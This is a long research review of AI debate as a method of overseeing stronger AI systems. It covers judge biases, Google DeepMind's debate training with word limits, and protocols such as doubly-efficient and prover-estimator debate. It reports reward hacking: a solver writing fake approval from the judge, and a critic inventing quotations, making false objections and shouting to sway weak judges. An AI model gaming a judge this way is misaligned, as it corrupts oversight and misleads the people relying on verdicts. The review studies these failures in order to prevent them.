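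The right side always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and always second in the other two, so comparing the speaking orders also means comparing two pairs of stories. The second pair may have been harder for people. Six AI models that judged the same baseline dialogues did better on that pair, with 8 of 12 verdicts right compared with 5 of 12 on the first. This hints that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but AI judges may have their own order preferences.

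An earlier experiment found the opposite preference. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had AI models debate 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in nearly every pairing of models. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment could not measure how this advantage affects accuracy.

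The two results are compatible. In the 2025 debates, the second speaker read the opponent's latest argument before replying, and also had the last word. In the detective debates, the second speaker also went last, but its rebuttal answered a summary of the accusation planned in advance instead of what the opponent actually said, so it lost much of the benefit of replying. One experiment also used human judges, while the other used an AI model.

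Having both sides write at the same time, as OpenAI's researchers did in 2019, removes the advantage of replying within a round. The judge must still read one side first, so Carro and colleagues showed the judge each of their simultaneous debates in both orders. Developers using human judges could show each order to half of them.

### Extra reasons that nobody answered

Liu and colleagues kept the opponent's turns unchanged so that any difference in verdicts would come from the altered side. But this meant the opponent could answer an extra reason only by accident, and in a debate the opponent's answers are supposed to protect the judge.

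The necklace story seems to contain such an accident. The colonel's main planned defence was that the hostess had put his coat in a closet when he arrived, so he couldn't have used its pockets. The judge who mentioned the pockets chose him anyway. In most cases, though, the experiment measured how people respond to reasons that go unanswered. This helps predict what happens when a debater makes more claims than the opponent has time to refute, but an opponent with time to reply might reduce or cancel the effect.

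The opponent also had no chance to add reasons of its own. In training, both debaters could learn to write longer cases. Their advantages might then cancel out, leaving the judge with more to read and no better idea of who is right.

The way the researchers chose the dialogues also makes the results harder to generalise. Six AI models judged every altered dialogue, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the altered side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The results therefore apply to manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge, and a typical longer case might have less effect. In the verbosity dialogues, this screening may also have favoured unusually convincing extra reasons.

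This selection is partly realistic for AI debate, since training also favours arguments that persuade a judge. But the researchers told their debaters which techniques to use and did not test whether debaters would discover them through training.

### Would a checklist help?

Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess each side's evidence, logic and answers to counterarguments before they choose a winner, but have not tested this. *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, an earlier proposal by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, recommends recording judges' reasons along with their verdicts, ideally with reference to a scoring rubric. That would help researchers find out what sways judges. But reasons written after the verdict may only justify it, so a checklist that judges complete first has a better chance of changing the verdict.

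The checklist's questions matter a great deal. An AI grader had already given both sides of the detective debates at least 27 points out of 30 on a rubric adapted from Public Forum debate. The rubric covered clarity, organization, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. Human judges then picked the culprit about half the time. A rubric like this measures how well each side argues, and a side can argue very well while accusing an innocent person.

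Research on AI judges gives further reasons for caution:

- *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) includes examples in which checklists brought two AI models closer to human ratings and moved a third further away.
- *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with one another about the quality of summaries, but not with human experts.
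- *ArguAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that scored students' short arguments against a rubric. Its most common error was to give credit for reasoning when a student had only elaborated on a claim.

The last of these mistakes is the most relevant to longer cases. A human judge who uses a checklist to rate how much support each side gives might likewise reward a debater for saying more.

A better question for each reason might be whether it points to one suspect more than the other. In the necklace story, both the colonel and Fiona had gone to the restroom near the bedroom, so access to the bedroom did little to distinguish them. Yet of the 13 judges who relied mainly on opportunity, only two were right. The checklist could also ask whether the other side had answered the reason, which would have directed the judge who cited the colonel's pockets to the point about his coat. Judges can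 manage two questions about each of four reasons, but with forty reasons they would probably skip some, so the checklist would work best alongside a claim budget.

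## Google DeepMind's debate training: what a word limit on the critic changed

The detective-story experiment left open whether debaters would learn to write longer cases on their own. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can happen. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model in debates about mathematics, and in early runs its criticisms grew much longer and began to win almost every time. The judge was a weaker AI model, so the result applies to human judges only by analogy. It is still relevant because it shows what training does when a judge rewards length, and because large-scale debate training would usually use a model as the judge too.

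### One model in two roles

In each debate, Alice solves a competition mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution. A single model, similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both parts with different instructions and learns from both. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays fixed during training. It reads the problem, the solution and the criticism, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice and Bob can also reason out of sight of each other and the judge.

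The judge gives eight independent verdicts on every debate. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the rest, so six verdicts for Alice give her 0.75 and him 0.25. Unlike in the debates about stories, nobody assigns Alice a wrong answer to defend. But Bob gains whenever the judge rejects her answer, even if it is right.

The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, because developers need debate most when they don't have the correct answers. The judge model could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than the model it supervised for most of the training.

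For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice without Bob. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy eventually fell. This is reward hacking, which means earning more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. Alice learned to write remarks that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

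One of these solutions answered a problem in which a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top letter. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice reasoned that any combination of the first seven letters might be left, which gives 2⁷, or 128, possibilities. But she assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and before any other typing. It could also have been typed in the morning or arrive later in the afternoon, and counting these cases too gives 704. Alice then filled much of her solution with imaginary approval from Bob and the judge, restated her answer many times and added "Easy win," and the judge accepted the solution.

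### When Bob could write as much as he liked

Adding a critic did not solve the problem at first. In preliminary runs with no length limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and he soon won on almost all the problems. Many of Alice's answers must have been correct, so the judge was rejecting good solutions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in their post about the same project, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

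Kenton and colleagues blame the judge's verbosity bias, a known weakness of AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites research in which strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time but were biased towards longer answers. Khan and colleagues had found the same bias in GPT-4-Turbo, where it made some verdicts wrong. In the Google DeepMind runs, Bob could also learn to exploit it.

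A judge who nearly always sides with Bob can teach Alice very little. Suppose the judge initially votes for Alice 80% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. Her average reward is then 0.5 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. If long criticisms reduce these figures to 4% and 2%, the difference in reward falls to 0.02. About 72% of her right answers would get none of the eight votes, so they would earn the same reward as most of her wrong ones.

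Bob probably needed the extra length to dominate, though it may not have been his only advantage. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that he reads Alice's solution before writing, while she has to produce one that will withstand any criticism he might think of. But Bob still went second in the later runs, where his criticisms had to be short, and he no longer won almost everything.

Kenton and colleagues describe these early runs in only a few sentences, without reporting how long the criticisms became or how quickly Bob took over. They also did not count Bob's claims, so he may have raised more and more objections or written at greater length about one. Still, they think that exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

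### Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words

To fix this, Kenton and colleagues gave Bob a word limit and reduced his reward in proportion to how far he exceeded it. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. The limit also applied to Alice's reply in debates where she gave one, but not to her original solution.

With these limits, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same for much longer than without a critic. Alice's accuracy rose and then levelled off instead of falling. Training went similarly at all three limits and reached similar peaks. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy remained stable. This might be a mild form of what happened without a limit. There are no results for limits such as 300 or 500 words, so it is unclear how much longer the criticisms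 could get before the judge became unreliable.

The word limit may leave Bob too little room to explain a real mistake. Kenton and colleagues say the limits kept him from expressing some arguments clearly, even where more detail might have helped the judge. They did not measure how often this happened. Competition problems have fairly short solutions, and one wrong step can often be described in a few sentences. A flaw in a large program or a research plan might take several pages to explain, so a limit that works for mathematics could protect whoever made the mistake.

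Limiting length also does not seem to be enough without an opponent. In a separate experiment without Bob, Alice had to write her solution in numbered steps, each with a character limit, to make her work easier to check. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary training without a critic, and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format distracted the model from the mathematics, so this was not a clean test of shorter solutions.

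### Instructions to name a single error

Bob's instructions also discouraged him from making many claims, which makes the effect of the word limit harder to isolate. In both versions of the instructions, the researchers told him to find the "single, outcome-changing error" in a wrong solution and to leave out minor issues. If he could find no error, one version told him to confirm that Alice was right, and the other told him to point out the part of her solution that deserved the most attention.

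This resembles a claim budget of one, but Bob lost no reward for naming a second error, whereas OpenAI's researchers had made their cap of two to four claims a rule of the debate. Training can override an instruction that the reward does not support. Early on, Bob often conceded that Alice was right. By the end of training he rarely did, and he behaved the same way under both versions, including the one that told him to be honest.

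The instruction to name one error did not always limit Bob to one complaint. In one case, Alice had correctly found every value of *x* for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. Bob announced a single decisive error, then made three complaints in fewer than 100 words. He said that she had used an equation where it did not apply, that she had wrongly excluded *x* = 1, and that she had not shown her list of solutions to be complete. All three were unfounded. For example, Alice was right to exclude *x* = 1, because the sequence would then start with 0 and continue with 1, and no number multiplied by 0 gives 1. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the criticism.

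At the earlier rate of about 30 words per claim, Bob could fit one or two claims into 50 words and five into 150, so shorter limits probably reduced both words and claims. Like the detective-story experiment, this one therefore cannot separate the effect of length from that of the number of claims. A useful follow-up would train one critic to make a single objection of any length and another to make any number of objections within 100 words.

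### Did Alice get better at mathematics?

The best accuracy that each kind of training reached on problems held back for testing was as follows:

| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with a word-limited critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the true answers | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers gives a rough ceiling for what a judge could achieve. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and this ceiling, or only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the peak is higher with debate than with the judge alone. They acknowledge that this figure is too high, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

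Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because developers who don't know the true answers would not know when to stop training. Without a critic, accuracy declined as training continued, but debate let developers keep training without losing much. Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch of training examples taught Alice to solve problems.

These figures compare training with and without a critic. Every debate run in the comparison had a word limit, so the figures show that debate with short criticisms can work. Only the preliminary runs provide evidence that the limit was necessary.

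### Short criticisms that are false

The word limit stopped Bob's criticisms from getting ever longer, but he still had reason to make false ones. Late in training, he mainly pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge often found convincing, or complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number could be complex.

Complaints of the second kind seldom won most of the eight votes, but they sometimes won a few. Even one vote gives Bob a reward of 0.125, while he can expect almost nothing if he concedes. A weak objection therefore has a higher expected reward than conceding whenever it might confuse the judge, with or without a word limit.

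Brown-Cohen and Kenton found many silly attempts to impress the judge in the transcripts. Bob wrote in capital letters and insisted that a solution had a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They don't mind in principle if he lies. After training, developers would use only Alice's solutions and discard Bob's criticisms, so his job is to attack as hard as possible, like a defence lawyer who argues for every client. Still, they say this behaviour doesn't inspire confidence. It would be more harmful if people relied on the verdicts themselves, for example to decide whether software is safe, because a false criticism that won would then lead to a wrong decision rather than only add noise to the training signal.

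Short false criticisms do less damage when the judge checks them. In one debate with a limit of 100 words, Alice had to minimise the product of two sums that add up to 8. The first sum consisted of three positive ratios whose product is 1, and the second of their reciprocals. She assumed that the first sum could be as low as about 3.62. Bob replied in about 75 words that this value was impossible. He was right, because it would require all three ratios to be equal. Since their product is 1, each would be 1, and the two sums would add up to 6 instead of 8. The judge confirmed this with a long calculation. It had also checked the false criticism about logarithms this way, and these checks led it to the right verdict in both debates.

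Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible answer to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems itself. Bob now relied mostly on bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, accused her of misreading problems she had read correctly, and put his claims in bold and capitals. The judge was easily swayed, despite instructions to ignore persuasive language and be critical of what Bob said.

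The MATS debates between a proposer and a critic, mentioned earlier, also had a length limit, but it was 768 tokens at a time, several times as much as Google DeepMind allowed Bob. The critic learned to condemn almost every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In some debates the critic first agreed with a solution and then attacked it when nobody could reply. A length limit is therefore not enough to stop false criticisms from winning.

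However, the solver in those experiments kept getting better at mathematics even while the judge got worse. A small difference in reward between right and wrong answers can apparently be enough for the solver to learn from. The comparison also cannot show that a tighter word limit would have kept the judge reliable. The models and the order of turns also differed, and according to Kenton and colleagues, the problems were so easy that the model could already solve most of them before training.

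### Letting Alice reply

If the judge cannot check a criticism, Alice can explain what is wrong with it. Kenton and colleagues tested this by giving her one reply, with the same word limit as Bob. The weakened judge's verdicts stayed reliable longest when Alice could reply, and became unreliable soonest when there was no critic. When Bob criticised her solution and she could not reply, the result was in between. Alice's accuracy was also highest with a reply and lowest without a critic. With a reply, it came close to her accuracy under the normal judge without one. In preliminary tests, the extra turn did not help the normal judge, probably because its verdicts were already staying reliable.

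In one of these debates, Bob asked the judge to check a derivative in Alice's solution without saying what was wrong with it. Alice replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge sided with her. She also learned to use bold text and capitals in her replies, and to accuse Bob. The researchers call the better verdicts a tentative point in favour of extra turns, but admit that this was not the behaviour they had hoped for.

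Experiments with untrained debaters have found little benefit from replies. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested such debaters with AI judges on nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Reducing debates from three turns per side to one had no significant effect on accuracy.

Elasky and colleagues reached a similar result with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One AI model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy in three of the five pairs of models they tested. In those three pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening did about as well as judges who read the whole debate. The two kinds of judge agreed on 94% to 99% of verdicts.

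Giving judges more text from one side did not help them as a critic did. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also had two consultants each defend their own solution. One judge did no better than with a single consultant, and another did significantly worse. An independent check of the solution did help.

Training probably explains why replies mattered at Google DeepMind but not in the other two studies. The critics that Elasky and colleagues used had not learned to win regardless of whether they were right. They could agree with a correct solution, and most of their mistakes were approvals of incorrect ones, so a reply had few invented objections to expose. Bob learned to invent objections, which gave Alice's reply more to correct. If this is right, tests on models not trained to debate will underestimate how much a debater needs the chance to reply.

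The two pairs of models that did not benefit from debate suggest another risk. Without a critic, one of the judges checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, depending on the format. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and tended instead to summarise what the two sides had said. Its overall accuracy barely changed, but the critics in these pairs were no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and none had trained against it. A trained critic could exploit a judge that repeats claims without checking them, however short those claims are.

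In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later version of their results, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal conclude that the judge must be above some threshold of ability for debate to help. Like Google DeepMind's weakened judge, a person judging a dispute beyond their expertise cannot work out the answer alone, so they may resemble that judge more than the normal one. A word limit on the critic would spare them a long list of objections, but they might still believe a short, false one. No one has yet trained debaters against human judges to find out how often this would happen.

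## Protocols in which the judge checks only a few claims

Several protocols with mathematical guarantees limit how much the judge has to check rather than how much the debaters can write. The opponent or a random draw selects a small part of the text, and the judge examines only that part. Making more claims then adds little to the judge's work, but the judge has to get those few checks right.

### Doubly-efficient debate

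The 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols that an honest debater could follow with a feasible amount of computation. Their example is an AI system that drafts laws or contracts. Every passage has to be right, because a misplaced comma can cost millions, but having experts read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive.

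In its simplest form, the protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out her entire argument in small steps, each of which a person could check.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong, or accepts the argument.
3. The judge examines only that step and whatever it directly relies on. If it is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise, Alice wins.

"Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work. If a procedure that sometimes asks for human judgments could settle the question in *T* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps, and the number of human judgments stays constant as *T* grows. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version for human answers that vary at random, and checked that proof by computer.

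This protocol avoids obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw, because Alice has to write out every step and Bob can check them all with about as much effort as she spent. But many arguments are too large to write out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a big software change, for which Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works before Bob had criticised any of it.

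### One disputed addition

A sum of 16 terms shows how little the judge has to check. Suppose the terms are 3, 8, 5, 2, 7, 1, 9, 4, 6, 3, 8, 4, 1, 7, 3 and 6, which add up to 77. Alice says the total is 87 and writes out all 15 additions:

| Stage | Alice's additions |
|---|---|
| Pairs | 3 + 8 = 11, 5 + 2 = 7, 7 + 1 = 8, 9 + 4 = 13, 6 + 3 = 9, 8 + 4 = 12, 1 + 7 = 8, 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Groups of four | 11 + 7 = 18, 8 + 13 = 31, 9 + 12 = 21, 8 + 9 = 17 |
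| Groups of eight | 18 + 31 = 49, 21 + 17 = 38 |
| Total | 49 + 38 = 87 |

Fourteen of the fifteen additions are correct. Bob says the tenth is wrong, so the judge reads its three numbers, sees that 8 + 13 is not 31, and rules for Bob. A judge who checked one addition at random would have had a 7% chance of finding the mistake.

With 1,024 terms, Alice would write 1,023 additions, and the judge would still check just one. Alice cannot hide a false step among true ones as long as Bob can find it, and Bob cannot overwhelm the judge with objections because he gets only one. With recursion, as in the prime-counting example, Alice would not have to write out every step. The debaters would reach a single term after four rounds, or after ten with 1,024 terms.

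### How much does the judge have to read?

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, turned this into a general measure. The Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no problem *f*, or DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits that the judge must read, from the debate and the problem itself, to be sure of the right verdict. If a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, then

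DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂ *s* + 3.

The proof works like the sum. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one he says is wrong. In a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for its two inputs and its output. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

The judge cannot get by with much less. If each of the *n* bits in a problem can affect the answer, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, and choosing what to read at random saves at most about three. The main theorem is

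PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}.

PSPACE/poly contains the problems that debate can settle efficiently, including those where the judge gets a short list of hints for each problem size. According to the theorem, a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log *n* can settle all of these problems and no others.

However, the theorem measures bits, not the effort of understanding them. "Clause 41 is unenforceable" is a short claim, but a judge might need legal training to assess it. The proof also assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and can always find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge's share stays this small with realistic debaters, and whether debates between language models follow the same pattern.

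### Prover-estimator debate

Without that assumption, obfuscated arguments become a problem again. *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute, cites them as a reason to expect that debate training will not lead to even approximate honesty.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduced prover-estimator debate in June 2025. The protocol keeps recursion but changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and does not have to pick out a false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and argues that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question that a person can answer.

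In the earlier example of an unsafe dam, Bob could only guess which of Alice's claims was wrong: that the clay was watertight, or that watertight clay would make the dam safe. Under the new rules he can give each claim a 50% chance of being true. Alice now has to identify an error in his figures, and she can't, because if she insists that 50% is too low for the clay, she will be right about half the time, which is consistent with Bob's figure.

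The protocol has two guarantees:

- **Completeness:** An honest Alice always wins if she can split her claim into subclaims that she can settle and that support it in a stable way.
- **Soundness:** An honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, with computing effort comparable to hers, whether or not her argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims cannot greatly change the probability of the main claim. Suppose Alice's argument has 30 steps, all of which must hold, and Bob assigns each one a probability of 97%. The chance that they all hold could then be as low as 10%, because each step might fail in different circumstances. To win, Alice would have to show that one of the probabilities should be closer to 100%, and a human judge may not be able to tell the difference. A program with many overlapping tests is a better case for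 her, because the tests together can be convincing even if Bob doubts each one a little.

Prover-estimator debate therefore solves only part of the problem. Obfuscated arguments lose on average, but so do unstable honest arguments, because the protocol provides no way to distinguish them. Alice needs only one stable argument for a true claim, but some true claims may not have one. The honest physics arguments from OpenAI's debates, with 30 or more claims each, might well be unstable.

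Soundness also depends on the order in which the debaters learn. The proof fixes Alice's strategy first and then constructs a good reply for Bob by playing Alice repeatedly against herself, whereas real training usually changes both debaters at once. According to a footnote in the July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, an earlier version of the theorem relied on an incorrect definition of stability, and three researchers who then joined as co-authors found and fixed the error.

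### The October 2026 protocol

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and marks each one true or false. Her marks must support her answer under a rule that everyone accepted in advance, such as a majority vote. If Bob shows that her answer is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random and the process repeats. After *d* levels, a person answers the remaining question.

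Bob needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which subclaim is false. He gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of mistakes that would overturn Alice's answer has a total weight of at least 1. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible, and this minimum is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, *ρ*. He then picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's answer is wrong, he has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of picking a subclaim that she marked wrongly.

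The claim in the earlier example is true if most of 99 research papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do and her conclusion is wrong, at least 17 of those 66 do not support it. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 26% chance of catching her, so *ρ* is about 4. If she claims support from only 50, as in the earlier version, *ρ* rises to 50. For an argument whose steps must all hold, *ρ* equals the number of steps.

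The main theorem is that if Alice's answer is wrong, then

P(Alice loses) ≥ *ρ*⁻ᵈ.

With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a dishonest Alice. About 190 runs are enough to catch her with 95% probability, although three levels of 99 subclaims contain nearly a million final questions. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument never loses a run, so a single loss proves that she was wrong, provided the person who answered the final question was right.

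This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average like the soundness guarantee of prover-estimator debate. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. This should make training easier, because neither debater has to wait for the other to settle on a strategy.

Li and colleagues proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. To be wrong with probability at most *ε*, Bob and the judge must ask at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*ᵈ questions between them. This assumes that the final questions are all different and that the protocol can learn about human judgment only by asking. The logarithmic bound is much lower because it assumes Bob already knows where the mistake is, whereas this one includes the questions needed to find it.

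Chen, Kalai and Xi's *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent, so a single AI system proves its answer to the judge. Li and colleagues explain that the method works if the answer would survive errors in a small share of the human judgments, or if those judgments have a simple algebraic structure. It also needs a complete description of the calculation at the start, while Li and colleagues' protocol lets Alice break down her argument as she goes.

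### When some checking was worse than none

In these protocols, the rules tie the verdict to the claim that the judge checks. A small simulation with AI judges shows what can happen without that link.

The debates were about three invented continents, each with a page-long description. There were 106 questions, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy compared with another's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, argued for the right and wrong answers over three rounds. Both could read the description, but the judge could not. The judge could put a limited number of assertions from the debate to an "oracle", another copy of the model, which checked them against the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

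The judge was either the same model as the debaters or a much smaller one, Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. Each figure is based on 318 debates, except in the test with 20 checks, which had only 39.

| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

With two checks, the larger judge made about five times as many mistakes as with none. The smaller judge's mistakes also increased, but some of the increases are small enough to be due to chance. With 20 checks, the dishonest debater lost all 39 debates. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a dishonest debater who won 7% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of losing all 39.

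The simulation's write-up gives two main explanations, based on a reading of the debates, for why judges got some debates right without checks and wrong with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the oracle had rejected an assertion by the honest debater that was true or nearly true. In one debate, the judge asked whether a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", which made the honest side look unreliable.

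In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, it had checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed the claim, and the judge wrongly took this as support for the debater's whole argument. A debater who makes many true but minor claims gives such a judge more chances to make this mistake.

A more careful oracle might prevent most of the first problem. For the second, it would help to let the opponent choose which claim the judge checks, as Bob did with the disputed addition, and to require that the answer depend on that claim. The debaters had not trained against the judge. The author thought that people could make both mistakes too, but the simulation did not test human judges.

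### Resolving disagreements first

Another way to reduce what the judge must check is to have the AI systems settle some of their differences first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a procedure for this. Two models start with different answers and look for the crux, the premise or step that explains why they disagree. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five turns, and the judge reads the exchange and decides.

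The researchers tested this with weak AI judges on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions. On every question, exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. Averaged across all the tests, the judges' accuracy was as follows:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
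| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

Resolving disagreements clearly beat debate, which did no better than choosing between the two models at random. Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than any of the procedures.

The judges also verified little. The models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and when they did, one of the judges accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. This is dangerous when both models settle on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The researchers assume that the models are trying to find the truth. AI debate is meant to work without that assumption, and two models trying to get a false answer accepted could simply agree on it. With two stronger judges, debate did about three points better than resolving disagreements.

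### What if the judge is wrong?

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that theories of debate usually define correctness by human judgment. The proofs in these theories therefore offer no protection on questions that people consistently get wrong. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists possible causes of such errors, including limited attention, prior beliefs and moral blind spots.

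*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows, according to Carro and colleagues, that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. The paper also argues that a judge's average accuracy is the wrong measure, since debaters influence which claims the judge sees. If the protocol checks only one claim, that claim decides the debate, so debaters have a strong reason to steer towards one the judge is likely to get wrong.

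Long arguments can put the honest side at a disadvantage when judges make consistent errors. Suppose judges consistently reject one true step in every 1,000, and a dishonest Bob knows which steps these are. If an honest Alice writes out 1,000 correct steps, there is a 63% chance that judges would reject at least one, and Bob can win by pointing to it. With 100 steps, the chance is about 10%. A dishonest Alice can instead build her argument around a false step that judges accept. Even if an honest Bob finds that step, he cannot win by pointing to it.

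Random errors are easier to handle. In the example with 190 runs, a judge who gets 1% of the final questions wrong would have an 85% chance of rejecting an honest Alice at least once. Having three judges answer each question and taking the majority answer would reduce that chance to about 6%, as long as their mistakes were independent.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest juries of diverse judges to make shared mistakes less likely. Carro and colleagues tested panels made up of copies of one AI model. When most members shared a false belief, the panel kept the error, and larger panels did no better. They did not test voting with diverse panels, so it is unclear how much diversity would help.

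Zhang and colleagues include human mistakes in their model, which has one AI system and no opponent. A person accepts a claim after it passes enough checks and rejects it as soon as it fails one. Suppose that on each check, the person passes a false claim 50% of the time and wrongly fails a true one 2% of the time. A false claim then has a 3% chance of passing five checks, and a true claim has a 90% chance. After 20 checks, the person has rejected almost all the false claims, but also a third of the true ones. More checking is not always better, especially if the person gets tired.

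Smaller checks may be easier, but people can still get them wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and combining them did not give a reliable answer.
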